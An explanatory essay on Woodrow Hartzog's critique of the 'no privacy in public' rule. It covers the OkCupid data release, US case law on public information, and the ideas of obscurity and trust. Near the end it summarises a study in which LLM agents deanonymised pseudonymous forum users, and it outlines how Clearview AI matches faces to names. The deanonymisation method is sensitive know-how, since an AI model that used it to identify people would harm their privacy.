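# Woodrow Hartzog's "The Public Information Fallacy" and the Legal Meaning of Public Data

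## What rule about public information was Hartzog arguing against?

*The Public Information Fallacy* is a 2019 Boston University Law Review article by Woodrow Hartzog, an American privacy scholar who then taught law and computer science at Northeastern University. Hartzog argues against the "no privacy in public" rule, which holds that people have no privacy claim over what they did in view of others, or over information that is already public. US judges, police, companies and researchers all rely on some version of this rule.

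One of his first examples is from May 2016, when two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, posted a file on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid to the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share data. They had copied the profiles between November 2014 and March 2015 without breaking into anything, by scraping, the automated extraction of large amounts of data from websites. According to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*, the file contained usernames, ages, genders, locations, religious opinions, and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions, including whether users ever took drugs and whether they would like to be tied up during sex.

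The students left out photographs and did not collect real names, but they kept the usernames. A username that someone also uses elsewhere can lead to a real name, and an age and a location narrow the search. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on Twitter that he could tie sexual preferences and histories to the real names of more than 10,000 of the users, with 90 percent accuracy. That was an estimate in a tweet, not a demonstration. Still, the reasons for taking the risk were thin. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016), in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*, explained that they had forgotten to scrape the profile texts and wanted to be able to go back for them, and that usernames are interesting in themselves. (Do people with "hot" in their username think they are more attractive?)

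When asked whether the researchers had tried to anonymize the file, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." Zimmer (2016), in *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science*, called this part of an "all-too-familiar refrain". The draft paper that accompanied the file made the same defence, claiming that the release of the data "merely presents it in a more useful form", as quoted by Hackett (2016) in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users*.

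The data was less clearly public than Kirkegaard made it sound. A Google search could turn up many of the profiles, with their photos, ages and sexual orientations, but only a logged-in user who had answered the same question could see someone's answer. In their FAQ, the students conceded that whether the data was public "depends on the definition used", but concluded that it was, because accounts were free, users could have marked any answer private, and OkCupid's terms warned that whatever people submitted might become publicly accessible. Yet they did not think this reasoning settled whether to release the profile photos, which were among the easiest things to see without logging in. They wrote that releasing the photos would be "a difficult ethical question", since facial recognition software might match the faces to Facebook accounts, and they also worried about disk space.

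The file did not stay up long. The framework's director told Retraction Watch, in *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), that his staff learned of the problem on a Wednesday, put the file behind a password the next morning and removed it on the Friday. OkCupid's copyright claim arrived that evening. The company also complained that the scraping broke its terms of service. According to the students, the Danish data protection agency asked questions and then dropped the case in July 2017.

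Hartzog was making this argument before the OkCupid release gave him an example. In a 2014 lecture at the University of North Carolina, reported by the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, he said that "no privacy in public" fails because "we don't even know what public information means", and he already had a list of five possible meanings. He opened a 2016 Slate essay, *There Is No Such Thing as "Public" Data*, with the OkCupid release. A draft of *The Public Information Fallacy* followed in 2017 on SSRN, an online repository for research papers. The 2019 version is 64 pages long. Much of it surveys how American courts and statutes use the word "public", and it repeats the Slate account of OkCupid almost word for word.

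### How the rule works in US law

In the United States, privacy lawsuits between private parties usually fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The relevant wrong is the public disclosure of private facts. Courts often take its definition from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977), a summary of judge-made law by an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under that definition, a plaintiff can sue someone who publicizes a matter of the plaintiff's private life if the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate concern with the matter.

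The official commentary then narrows this liability considerably. Nobody is liable for merely giving further publicity to information that is already public, or to what the person suing "leaves open to the public eye". This exception covers a date of birth in a public record, but not a tax return, because that record is closed to inspection.

Hartzog quotes the bluntest version of this rule from *Gill v. Hearst Publishing Co.* (1953), a California Supreme Court case. John Gill and his wife ran an ice cream and confectionery stand at the Farmers' Market in Los Angeles. A photographer took a picture of them sitting at the counter with John's arm around his wife. By the couple's account in a companion suit before the same court, the photographer was Cartier-Bresson, and he took the picture without their knowledge. Harper's Bazaar ran it in 1947 and the Ladies' Home Journal ran it in 1949. The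 Gills asked for $25,000.

The court held that the photograph on its own did not violate their privacy, because they had voluntarily struck the pose in a public market and "there can be no privacy in that which is already public". In the court's view, the magazine had only shown the scene to "a somewhat larger public" than the people who were there.

People who quote that line tend to leave out that the Gills won the appeal. The court let them rewrite their complaint to cover the article printed beside the photograph, a commentary on love. People also tend to leave out the judges' other grounds for their view of the picture, including press freedom and their finding that nothing in it was indecent.

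One judge, Jesse Carter, disagreed about the photograph, which shows at least five other people near the couple. He argued that doing something in view of a "tiny fraction of the public" is not consent to being seen by millions of magazine readers. He said the majority's reasoning would let anyone publish a photograph of a stranger whose buttons had given way in the street. In a similar case eleven years later, an Alabama court sided with a woman after a newspaper printed a picture of her with her skirt blown up at a county fair. New York's highest court also resisted the rule in 1970, holding that Ralph Nader's presence in a bank did not entitle anyone to find out how much he was withdrawing. Hartzog cites these cases but considers them too few and too inconsistent to amount to real resistance.

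A different body of law applies to government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable ones, and courts decide whether it limits a particular search by asking whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". That test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court protected a call that a man made from a public telephone booth. Two consecutive sentences in Justice Stewart's opinion have caused trouble ever since. He wrote first that whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even at home, gets no Fourth Amendment protection, and then that the Constitution may protect what someone "seeks to preserve as private, even in an area accessible to the public".

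Hartzog calls the sentences contradictory, and asks how anyone can be in a place accessible to the public without knowingly exposing themselves to it. "Contradictory" seems a little strong, because both sentences can be true of a caller who shuts the door of a phone booth, exposing his face but keeping his words private. But the sentences leave open how much exposure counts, and exposure to whom. Judges have had to choose between them, and have mostly followed the first. Brian Serr, a law professor whom Hartzog quotes, complained in the late 1980s that the Court had taken the phrase out of context and was using it to deny protection to anything exposed "even if exposed only to a very limited degree".

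In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had followed a car with the help of a hidden radio transmitter. The Supreme Court found no search, because a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. He conveys his route, stops and destination "to anyone who wanted to look". It did not matter whether anybody had looked, or that the police had needed a transmitter. Later rulings on long-term location tracking have limited *Knotts*, but the same reasoning has been applied well beyond cars. The FBI has maintained that it needs no warrant to use cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to find nearby phones, as long as its agents use them in public places. In 2014 a judge in Washington, D.C., held that women whom a man had photographed up their skirts had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because they were sitting in a public area in daylight. That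 ruling and the Alabama case of fifty years earlier illustrate the inconsistency Hartzog complains about.

Congress and federal agencies have written the same idea into statutes and regulations. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on how financial companies handle their customers' data, protects "nonpublic personal information". Under the Federal Trade Commission's rules for the Act, as they stood in 2018, this term excludes anything a company reasonably believes to be lawfully available to the general public from government records, legally required disclosures or "widely distributed media". The examples of such media include telephone books, newspapers, broadcasts and any website open to the general public "on an unrestricted basis", whatever the size of its audience. Hartzog writes that this covers everything from CNN.com to his cousin's family blog, which uses no names, does not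 appear in Google and has about twelve readers.

Under the same rules, a site still counts as unrestricted if it requires a password or a fee, as long as the general public can get access. The Danish students made a similar argument about free accounts on OkCupid, although OkCupid is not a bank and the rules did not apply to them. The drafters were more careful elsewhere, requiring a company to check whether the customer could have kept the information from the public and, if so, whether the customer did. The rules also protect a list of names and addresses drawn up from private financial information, such as account numbers, even if every name on it is in the phone book.

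### Why people defend the rule

The rule has good reasons behind it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher and one of the rule's best-known critics, has explained the most basic one. A shopper cannot insist that other people avert their eyes from what is in her trolley. If the law cannot stop them looking, it can hardly stop them remembering what they saw and telling someone else. Google made a similar point about Street View in 2007, when it said that its pictures were no different from what anyone could see walking down the street.

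Another argument for the rule is that it protects the press, which matters most when the subject of a story doesn't want it told. In *Gill* the majority worried that if everyone could veto photographs of themselves, no periodical could lawfully publish a picture of a parade or a street scene. Heidi Reamer Anderson, a legal scholar who defended "no privacy in public" in 2012, concluded that the law should not restrict the collection and reporting of truthful information that people have shared in public merely to prevent a perceived, potential harm to privacy.

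The rule also seems easy to apply. A photographer in the street or a reporter on deadline can ask "could anyone have seen this?" and answer without calling a lawyer. A test that weighed the size of the original audience against the purpose of the later one would leave both unsure, and a nervous editor who is unsure will often drop the story.

Another argument, that people waive their privacy by going out in public, is weaker. Carter pointed out in 1953 that courts applied waiver to hold-up victims, who had not chosen to give up their privacy.

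The argument about looking is strongest when applied to looking itself, and it gives less support to copying tens of thousands of people's answers to intimate questions into a file for strangers to download. The argument from clarity depends on people agreeing about what counts as public. OkCupid answers visible to any member who had answered the same question could count as public or not, depending on how one defines the word.

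### What Hartzog claimed

Nissenbaum and others had argued for years that people should be able to expect some privacy in public. Hartzog agrees, but he thinks they made little progress, partly because their argument accepts the idea of "public information" too readily, as if everyone knew what it meant. So he questions what "public" means instead.

His main thesis is that because "public information" has so many possible meanings, nobody should use it to justify surveillance or data practices "without first articulating a more precise meaning that recognizes what is at stake". People who rely on the label must say whether they mean, for example, that anyone could have seen the information, that many people did, or that some authority released it. They must also defend the values behind that choice, because Hartzog sees calling something public as a judgement about what the law should protect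 and what other people may do, not just a report of where the information was found.

He also makes the stronger claim that "nobody knows what 'public' means". This is false if read literally, and he does not hold to it. He says the Super Bowl halftime show is public under most definitions, and he does not object to phrases like "public school" or to legal terms such as "public figure" whose limits courts have worked out. He places the problem "at the margins", which is enough to support his thesis.

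Hartzog also doesn't want everything that people share to become off limits. He considers journalism and research for the public good invaluable, and accepts that there must be some workable way to decide what information should be open to all. "If everything is private, then nothing is, and we all suffer," he writes. So someone could accept his thesis and still defend the OkCupid release. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær began such a defense in their FAQ, which defines "public" as visible to anyone with a free account who has answered the same question. But they barely argued why being public in that sense should be enough to justify publishing tens of thousands of people's sexual preferences next to their usernames.

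## What can "public" mean, and what did Hartzog propose instead?

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær at least said what they meant by "public", but Hartzog thinks that most people who call information public don't say which of three ideas they have in mind. They may be describing how easy the information is to reach, how many people know it or how much society cares about it. They may mean only that it isn't private. Or they may mean that an authority entitled to release it for general use has done so.

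Suppose a woman runs a family blog that has about twelve readers and does not come up in Google. She posts a photograph of her father in a hospital bed, without his name, and a stranger copies it. Whether the photograph was public depends on which meaning of "public" we choose.

### Describing the information

Courts usually treat information as public when anyone who tried to look could have found it, whether or not anyone did. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police searched garbage bags that drug suspects had left at the curb. The Supreme Court held that they needed no warrant, because such bags are "readily accessible to animals, children, scavengers, snoops, and other members of the public" and the suspects had left them for a stranger to take away. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew over a backyard at 1,000 feet and spotted marijuana behind a ten-foot fence. The Court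 again ruled for the police, because anyone in a passing plane who glanced down could have seen the same plants.

Information can be called public if anyone could have seen it. To apply this definition, a judge has to guess who might have looked, from where, how good the view was and whether they would have understood it. No rules govern those guesses. Hartzog's complaint is roughly that they can be unrealistic, since few people flying over a stranger's house are checking the garden for marijuana. The definition is also the broadest. "In theory, virtually everything we do is accessible to someone, somewhere," he writes. It is the most useful definition for people who want to justify surveillance, because it covers so much and because a guess about who might have been looking is hard to disprove.

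The definition is broadest online. A federal court in Puerto Rico held in 2002 that people who put information on the internet expose it to "every conceivable interested party", even if the page is still under construction. By that standard the hospital photograph is public, because the daughter set no password and a stranger who somehow had the address could open the page.

If "public" means widely known, the picture is not public, because only about a dozen people have seen it. Hartzog takes his example of this meaning from *Sipple v. Chronicle Publishing Co.* (1984). Oliver Sipple helped stop an attempt to assassinate President Ford in 1975. Newspapers then reported that he was gay, which his parents and siblings had not known. He sued and lost. The California Court of Appeal observed that hundreds of people in New York, San Francisco and other cities already knew, and that he did not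 hide it. The court also considered the story newsworthy.

Hartzog finds this meaning easier to defend than free accessibility, since a court can look for evidence of what people knew without having to imagine a passer-by. But someone still has to decide how many people are enough, and in which community. Sipple was out to hundreds of people but not to his family, so a head count would make his sexuality look public even though the people whose knowledge mattered most to him didn't know.

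The remaining description of "public" is "of interest to society". William James Sidis had been a famous child prodigy and spent his adult life avoiding attention. The New Yorker ran a piece on what had become of him, he sued, and in 1940 a federal appeals court ruled against him. The court would allow some scrutiny of the private life of anyone who had become a public figure, but was "not yet prepared to say how far" it would go. Hartzog borrows an objection from the legal scholar Jonathan Mintz, who asked whether "newsworthy" means that people are curious or that their curiosity deserves to be satisfied. If curiosity is enough, Sidis became more public by avoiding attention, because his absence made people curious about him.

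On this test, whether the photograph is public depends on who the man in the bed is. Society has an interest in the hospital stay of a senator who has been telling voters that he is in perfect health, but not in that of a retired plumber, even though the blog has twelve readers in both cases.

American privacy law doesn't stick to one of these descriptions. Hartzog sums up the rule on public disclosure of private facts in one sentence, then points out that he used "public" three times with three different meanings: the audience, what was already out in the open, and what people may legitimately care about.

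### "Not private"

Hartzog asks the students in his privacy law course to define privacy, and almost every year one answers "everything that isn't public". When he later asks them to define "public", nearly every year someone says "everything that isn't private".

A definition like this is harmless when the law already defines what is protected. Copyright lawyers can use "public domain" for whatever copyright does not protect because a statute specifies what copyright covers. In a privacy case, though, the parties are arguing about what privacy law covers. If a judge rejects a claim because the information is "public", and means only that privacy law does not cover it, the reasoning is circular.

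It can be hard to tell when this is happening. A South Carolina court wrote in 1997 that "there is no right of privacy in public matters". Taken alone, the sentence could mean that what isn't private isn't private, but the words just before it show that the court was talking about facts of legitimate public interest. Hartzog is not quite consistent about how common the circular meaning is. Early in the article he suggests that it might be the most common one, but later he reports that most of the legal sources he reviewed don't explicitly adopt it. More likely, judges leave "public" vague and end up using the circular meaning without noticing.

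Defining "public" as "not private" doesn't settle whether the hospital photograph is public, because someone first has to decide whether the man in the bed has a privacy claim.

### Designated as public

Hartzog most favors defining public information as information that an authority has designated as public, which he calls "perhaps the most concrete" meaning. Public records are the usual example. Before releasing them, officials are supposed to consider exemptions, including privacy, and people who run open-data projects often remove names or control who gets access. Somebody has therefore weighed the risks and decided that the benefits, such as holding a government to account or helping researchers, justify them. Other people can also tell that they are meant to use the released information.

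No authority released the hospital photograph, so it is not public in this sense. The stranger who copied it might reply that the daughter designated it as public herself by not setting a password, but counting a missing password as designation would make designation the same as free accessibility.

The problem with designation is that it can reinforce itself. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter found the name of a deceased rape victim in court records, and his station broadcast it. Georgia law made it a crime to publish rape victims' names, and the victim's father sued. The Supreme Court held that a state may not penalize the accurate publication of a name taken from court records that are open to the public. It reasoned that Georgia, by putting the name in those records, "must be presumed to have concluded" that doing so served the public interest.

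That is an odd thing to presume about Georgia, whose legislature had made publishing the name a crime. The Court did have a serious concern, which was that reporters who could be sued for repeating official records would retreat into "timidity and self-censorship". But the ruling also illustrates what Hartzog calls bootstrapping. The government reduces someone's privacy by releasing a record, and the record's public status then defeats any later complaint. The person may have had no choice about providing the information, since governments routinely compel people to hand over their addresses, photographs and relatives' names.

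Information sometimes becomes public without anyone weighing whether it should. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name that the authorities had released by mistake. The Supreme Court protected the newspaper, partly because the government had supplied the name. Other judges have looked more closely at how much privacy a person gave up. In 1994, a federal appeals court held that a man's HIV status did not automatically become a public record when he filed a claim with a New York City commission and reached an agreement to resolve it.

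So the case for designation depends on how sound the decision to designate was. Hartzog also notes that authorities designate only a tiny share of the world's information as public, and the Super Bowl halftime show, for example, was public without any official designating it.

### Obscurity and trust

For everything else, Hartzog accepts that courts will keep asking how exposed information was. He wants them to assess exposure more realistically by considering two things people rely on when deciding what to share.

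Obscurity is the degree to which information is unlikely to be found, understood or remembered. People gossip in a restaurant full of strangers because the strangers are probably not listening and will have forgotten by morning. People rely on obscurity online too. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) describes internet users who keep their pages out of search engines, write under pseudonyms and split their identities across several profiles. It proposes that the law use a continuum to decide what to protect, instead of a line between secret and not secret.

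How obscure something is depends on whether a search finds it, how long it lasts, whether an outsider could understand it and whether it identifies anyone. It also depends on the money, motivation and prior knowledge of the person looking. The hospital photograph is fairly obscure by these measures, because Google does not find it and a stranger who came across it would see an unnamed old man in a bed. It is much less obscure to a neighbor who recognizes him and knows about the blog. It may also stay online for years, which makes it less obscure.

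People also rely on trust, which Hartzog and his frequent co-author Neil Richards define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of others. Unlike obscurity, which concerns who might find information, trust concerns the people who actually received it. American courts often ignore it. In 1988 an Ohio court treated a woman's conversation with her coworkers as public because she had talked freely about her experiences to the people around her. Hartzog would have the court consider what people in that setting customarily keep to themselves, what relationship the speaker had with her listeners, why she told them, and whether they had asked for the information. He would also consider whether one side had more power or sophistication, and whether anything said, or the design of a website, had implied discretion.

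The blog's readers are relatives, and the daughter posts to keep them up to date. An uncle who forwarded the picture to a newspaper would be breaking a trust that everyone in the family understands, even though nobody signed anything. That is harder to say of the stranger, who had no relationship with the family and promised them nothing. Trust helps explain why the daughter did not mean to address the world, but an argument that the stranger did wrong has to rely mostly on obscurity.

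Hartzog's best model for such a test comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy and freedom-of-information regulator. Its 2013 guidance said information was in the public domain only if it was "available in practice, not just in theory". Information did not qualify if finding it took "unrealistic persistence or specialised knowledge", even if a copy existed in a library or online. The regulator told officials to imagine an average member of the public who was interested enough to run some searches but had no special research skills. Officials were to apply the test as of the time of the request, so a fact revealed in open court could later drop out of the public domain. Being in the public domain was "not an automatic argument either for or against disclosure".

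The imagined searcher would not find the hospital photograph, so it would fall outside the public domain. However, Hartzog borrows this method from guidance that the regulator wrote for public bodies answering requests for information, not for judging what a stranger may copy from a blog.

### Are the new tests any better?

Showing that "public" is ambiguous proves that people who rely on the word should define it, but not that the law should protect more. A legislature could declare that everything online without a password is public, explain that it values free speech and easy research above privacy, and fully satisfy Hartzog's main thesis without helping the man in the hospital bed. To show that such a definition protects too little, Hartzog has to show that people rely on obscurity and trust, and that the law ought to respect this.

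Survey evidence suggests that people don't judge information simply by whether it is public. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Kirsten Martin, a business ethics scholar, and Nissenbaum started from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from. That fit depends on the kind of information, the person it describes, the sender, the recipient and the terms, such as whether the person consented or a company bought the data. Martin and Nissenbaum took facts that American governments often hold in public records, including voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership, and wrote short scenarios that systematically varied the details. The recipient might be a bank, an employer or a friend, and the source might be the person, the government or a data broker. Respondents rated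 how appropriate each scenario was.

Their ratings depended on these other details as well as on the kind of information, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a public record raises little or no privacy concern. In an earlier survey using the same method, *Measuring Privacy*, 569 respondents rated how well scenarios with different recipients and uses of the data met their privacy expectations. Martin and Nissenbaum report that the surrounding details made a systematic difference there too.

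The surveys give decent support to Hartzog's claim about expectations, though more for the role of trust than for that of obscurity. They mostly varied who had the information, how they got it and what they did with it, rather than how hard it was to find. Even if people rate a use of information as inappropriate, that doesn't show that the law should forbid it.

The new tests also involve much guesswork. Hartzog objects to free accessibility because judges must make assumptions about the knowledge, resources, motivations and abilities of "the public", but his own list for obscurity is nearly the same: it includes the resources, motivation and prior knowledge of whoever is searching. His version is an improvement only if someone specifies who the searcher is, as the British regulator did. American trade secret law does something similar. A company loses protection for information that is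 generally known or that others can find "without much time, trouble or expense", as the legal scholar Sharon Sandeen puts it, and courts decide such cases even though the line is not sharp. Trust is harder to define, because Hartzog lists things to consider without saying which should win when they conflict.

In *The Mythical Right to Obscurity*, Heidi Reamer Anderson says she thinks protecting obscurity in public would do too much harm. She begins with a Seattle police officer who punched a teenager during a jaywalking stop in June 2010. A bystander filmed it, and by the following January the video had more than 1.7 million views. People argued about race and police force, and the department reviewed its arrest tactics. Thirty years earlier, she writes, few people beyond the witnesses would have heard about it. She also describes a Maryland motorcyclist who posted a video of a plain-clothes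 officer with a gun stopping him for speeding. Six state troopers came to his home with a warrant and seized his computer, and he faced up to sixteen years in prison before a judge dismissed the wiretapping charges.

Anderson borrows her method from Daniel Solove, one of the privacy scholars she is criticizing, and weighs the harms of exposure against its benefits. She argues that the harms amount to injured dignity and people becoming more cautious about what they say or do in public, and that her opponents exaggerate both. She concludes that exposure should prevail in all but a few special cases, and she doesn't think she needs the First Amendment to reach that conclusion.

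Anderson probably understates the harms. She summarizes the injury to dignity by saying that exposure makes people "feel bad", sometimes for a very long time. But one of her examples is a woman who was targeted across the internet after a dispute over her dog's mess on a subway and who, according to a footnote, quit her job. Anderson's defense is also narrower than the rule Hartzog attacks. It covers private people who lawfully record and share what others did in public, but not government surveillance, so it doesn't justify what the officers did in *Greenwood* and *Ciraolo*.

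But the Seattle video is a difficulty for obscurity. A few bystanders saw the punch, and without the camera most of them would have forgotten the details. On obscurity alone, the officer has a fair claim to be left in peace. That claim fails because he was using the state's power on a member of the public, and people had good reason to know about it. Hartzog can say this too, since he treats relative power as part of trust and calls good journalism invaluable, but it is a judgement about what matters, not about how obscure the punch was.

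Jane Kirtley, a media law scholar, objects to practical obscurity on behalf of people who use public records. Practical obscurity is the Supreme Court's idea that records open in principle can stay private in effect because finding them takes great effort. Kirtley called it "misguided in principle and unworkable in practice" in the title of a 2015 article. In a passage Hartzog quotes, she argues that if records are public and presumably of public interest at their source, that interest "does not fade away" just because someone has gathered them in one place.

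Her worry has some basis in court decisions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal aid group for journalists, found 36 state court cases that relied on the ruling behind practical obscurity for a major part of the decision. Courts in five states had used it to hold that information already public elsewhere could be withheld when someone wanted it for a different purpose. These cases show that judges can use an argument for protecting individuals as a reason to close government files, though we can't tell from the count how many of the requests deserved to succeed.

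Hartzog cites both Anderson and Kirtley but does not answer them point by point. His general reply is that free speech should often prevail over privacy, and that courts should say so when it does. If a judge writes only that the information was public, nobody can tell whether she weighed the speech against the harm or never considered the harm. He thinks relying on the label also biases the decision against privacy, because "public" sounds like a fact and the person complaining then seems to be denying it.

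That answers the charge that he wants to silence people, and it would improve many judicial opinions. It is less useful to a reporter who has to decide on deadline whether to print a name. *Cox* gave reporters a rule they could apply at the courthouse, which was that they could print a name if it appeared in an open court record. Under Hartzog's tests, a court would consider the interests of the woman named in that record more fully, but the reporter might not learn whether printing her name was legal until after the lawsuit.

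## Can combining public facts or photographs invade privacy?

Kirtley was objecting to *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, a 1989 US Supreme Court decision that a list of public facts can be more private than the individual facts. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had described the family's company as dominated by organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three family members after they died, but would not release any it had on Charles Medico, who was still alive.

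### Rap sheets and courthouse files

An FBI rap sheet combined a person's birth date and physical description with the arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms that police forces around the country had reported. The FBI had rap sheets on more than 24 million people and usually kept each one until its subject turned 80. Much of the information in them was already public, in the sense that some courthouse or police station would show it to anyone who asked. The journalists argued that Medico therefore had little privacy left to protect.

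All nine justices sided with the FBI. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He pointed out that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the summary if it had been easy to get. Medico stood to lose what Stevens called "practical obscurity". The FBI had done what privacy scholars call aggregation, which means combining scattered pieces of information about a person into one record or searchable collection.

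A database can make public facts much quicker to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man has lived in 12 counties and that it takes five hours to travel to each courthouse and look him up. The whole search takes 60 hours, which is 3,600 times as long as a one-minute database query. Even if each courthouse took only half an hour, the search would take 360 times as long as the query. At five hours per courthouse, a searcher who had no idea which counties to visit would face roughly 3,000 counties and 15,000 hours of work, or more than seven years of full-time employment, while the query would still take one minute.

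Kirtley's point about public interest still holds, but far more people will look at records once they are gathered in one place. For example, a landlord who would never spend 60 hours looking into an applicant's past will readily do it if it takes a minute.

The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting a Freedom of Information Act exemption for law enforcement records whose release could be an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Stevens noted that privacy under the Act need not mean the same thing as privacy under the Constitution or in a lawsuit between individuals. The decision let the government withhold its own compilation, but did not stop a private company from collecting records from courthouses and selling them.

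Stevens also reasoned that the Act exists to show what the government is doing, and that Medico's record would reveal little about how the Defense Department awards contracts. He turned this into a general rule against releasing rap sheets on private citizens to third parties. Justices Blackmun and Brennan agreed with the result but thought the rule was too broad. They worried that it would block the release of a rap sheet showing a congressional candidate's conviction for tax fraud. That worry seems right. A court can accept that the candidate loses some privacy when records are aggregated and still decide that voters should know about the conviction.

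### Following someone in public

The same idea later arose in Fourth Amendment law. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a Jeep without a valid warrant and tracked it for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of location data. *Knotts* seemed to allow this, because anyone could have watched the Jeep on public roads. The Supreme Court ruled against the police, but the majority relied on the fact that they had physically intruded on the vehicle by attaching the device.

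Five justices were willing to go further. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, argued that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for a month used to take a large team of officers, so people reasonably assumed that police would not do it in most investigations. Alito didn't say where the limit was, but he concluded that four weeks was too long. Justice Sotomayor, writing separately, put more weight on what the combined record reveals. A month of trips can show someone's doctor, church, lawyer and lovers, even though any one of those trips may mean nothing to a passerby.

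In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court turned much of this reasoning into law. Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone company records containing 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search, even though Carpenter had often been in public and the phone companies already had the data. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. Hartzog cites *Jones* in his 2019 article but does not discuss *Carpenter*, which was decided between his 2017 draft and the final version.

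The latest ruling is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Court decided on June 29, 2026. Police had identified a bank robber with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say whose phones were at a given place and time. The case involved only a few hours of data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), but the Court held by six votes to three, with Alito among the dissenters, that obtaining it was still a search. Okello Chatrie had opted into Google's location history, but Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority left it to lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid.

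*Chatrie* protects more than *Carpenter* did, but it does not clearly support the aggregation argument. A few hours of movements rarely reveal the overall pattern of someone's life. The Court seems to be protecting phone location data as a kind of record, however little of it the police collect. A geofence search aggregates data differently, by combining brief records about many people so that police can pick out one of them.

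### How much obscurity is left online?

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments but not private individuals. For individuals, the practical barrier Alito described has mostly been the work of finding and combining information, and language models can now do much of that work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can identify people who write under pseudonyms. To check the answers without exposing anyone who was trying to stay anonymous, they started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost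 between one and four dollars.

In a larger test, researchers tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarized what people had revealed about themselves, software shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose the best match and gave it a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of accepted matches were correct, the method found 45.1 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical technique.

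Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users "no longer holds". That conclusion is too strong if it covers every user, and they give some of the reasons themselves. The test profiles belonged to people who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. Those people were probably never very careful about anonymity, so they were easier to identify than most. The main tests also always included a correct match, which a real searcher can't count on.

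Another of their experiments suggests that people who post little are still reasonably obscure, but that those who have chatted for years under one name are much less so. They split the activity of Reddit users between a general film forum and several smaller ones, reduced it to film reviews, and tried to match the two halves. At 90 percent precision, they could match only 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Opinions about films that would not identify someone individually can often do so when combined.

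The researchers think a skilled investigator would have noticed everything the models did, and that the models mainly made the investigation cheap. That supports Hartzog's decision to count the searcher's resources as part of obscurity, but it also means a court's finding that something is obscure may soon be out of date. The tests used models such as GPT-5.2, which newer ones have already overtaken.

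### From a photograph to a name

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition mainly to police and other government agencies, has done something similar with faces. According to Justice Iyer (2026) in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, the company's software crawls websites such as YouTube, Instagram and Facebook and copies any photograph with a face in it, along with the page's title, description and link. It then measures the face and produces a faceprint, a numerical description that lets software match the face to other photographs. Clearview stores the picture, the faceprint and the link indefinitely.

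A customer who wants to identify someone uploads a photograph, perhaps a frame from a security camera. The software makes a faceprint of the person, compares it with stored faceprints, and returns the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. One link may lead to a staff page with the person's name, and another to a photograph from a church picnic or a political rally.

Copying the photographs does some damage by itself, because Clearview may keep a picture after its owner has deleted it. But the copied photographs are still hard to search. According to Iyer, Clearview had collected 30 billion images by 2023, and Clearview has since claimed more than 50 billion in its marketing. Someone who looked through 30 billion pictures at one per second, without sleeping, would need about 950 years. Indexing the pictures by faceprint removes this obscurity, because it lets a stranger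 search for a face. Clearview indexes everyone in the database, including people whom no police officer will ever look up, and does so before any customer runs a search.

If Clearview's crawler had found the family blog, leaving out the name would no longer protect the man in the hospital bed. Anyone with access to the database and another photograph of him could find the picture, and a link from a different page might give his name.

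Hartzog does not make this argument in *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), which mentions face scanning only in a quotation about police scanning the crowd at the 2001 Super Bowl. He argues against facial recognition in work written with the philosopher Evan Selinger. In their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they called for a ban because faces are hard to hide or change, cameras can capture them from a distance, and governments and companies already hold enormous collections of named photographs. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, they added that asking for consent would not solve the problem, because people cannot judge how losing their obscurity will harm them.

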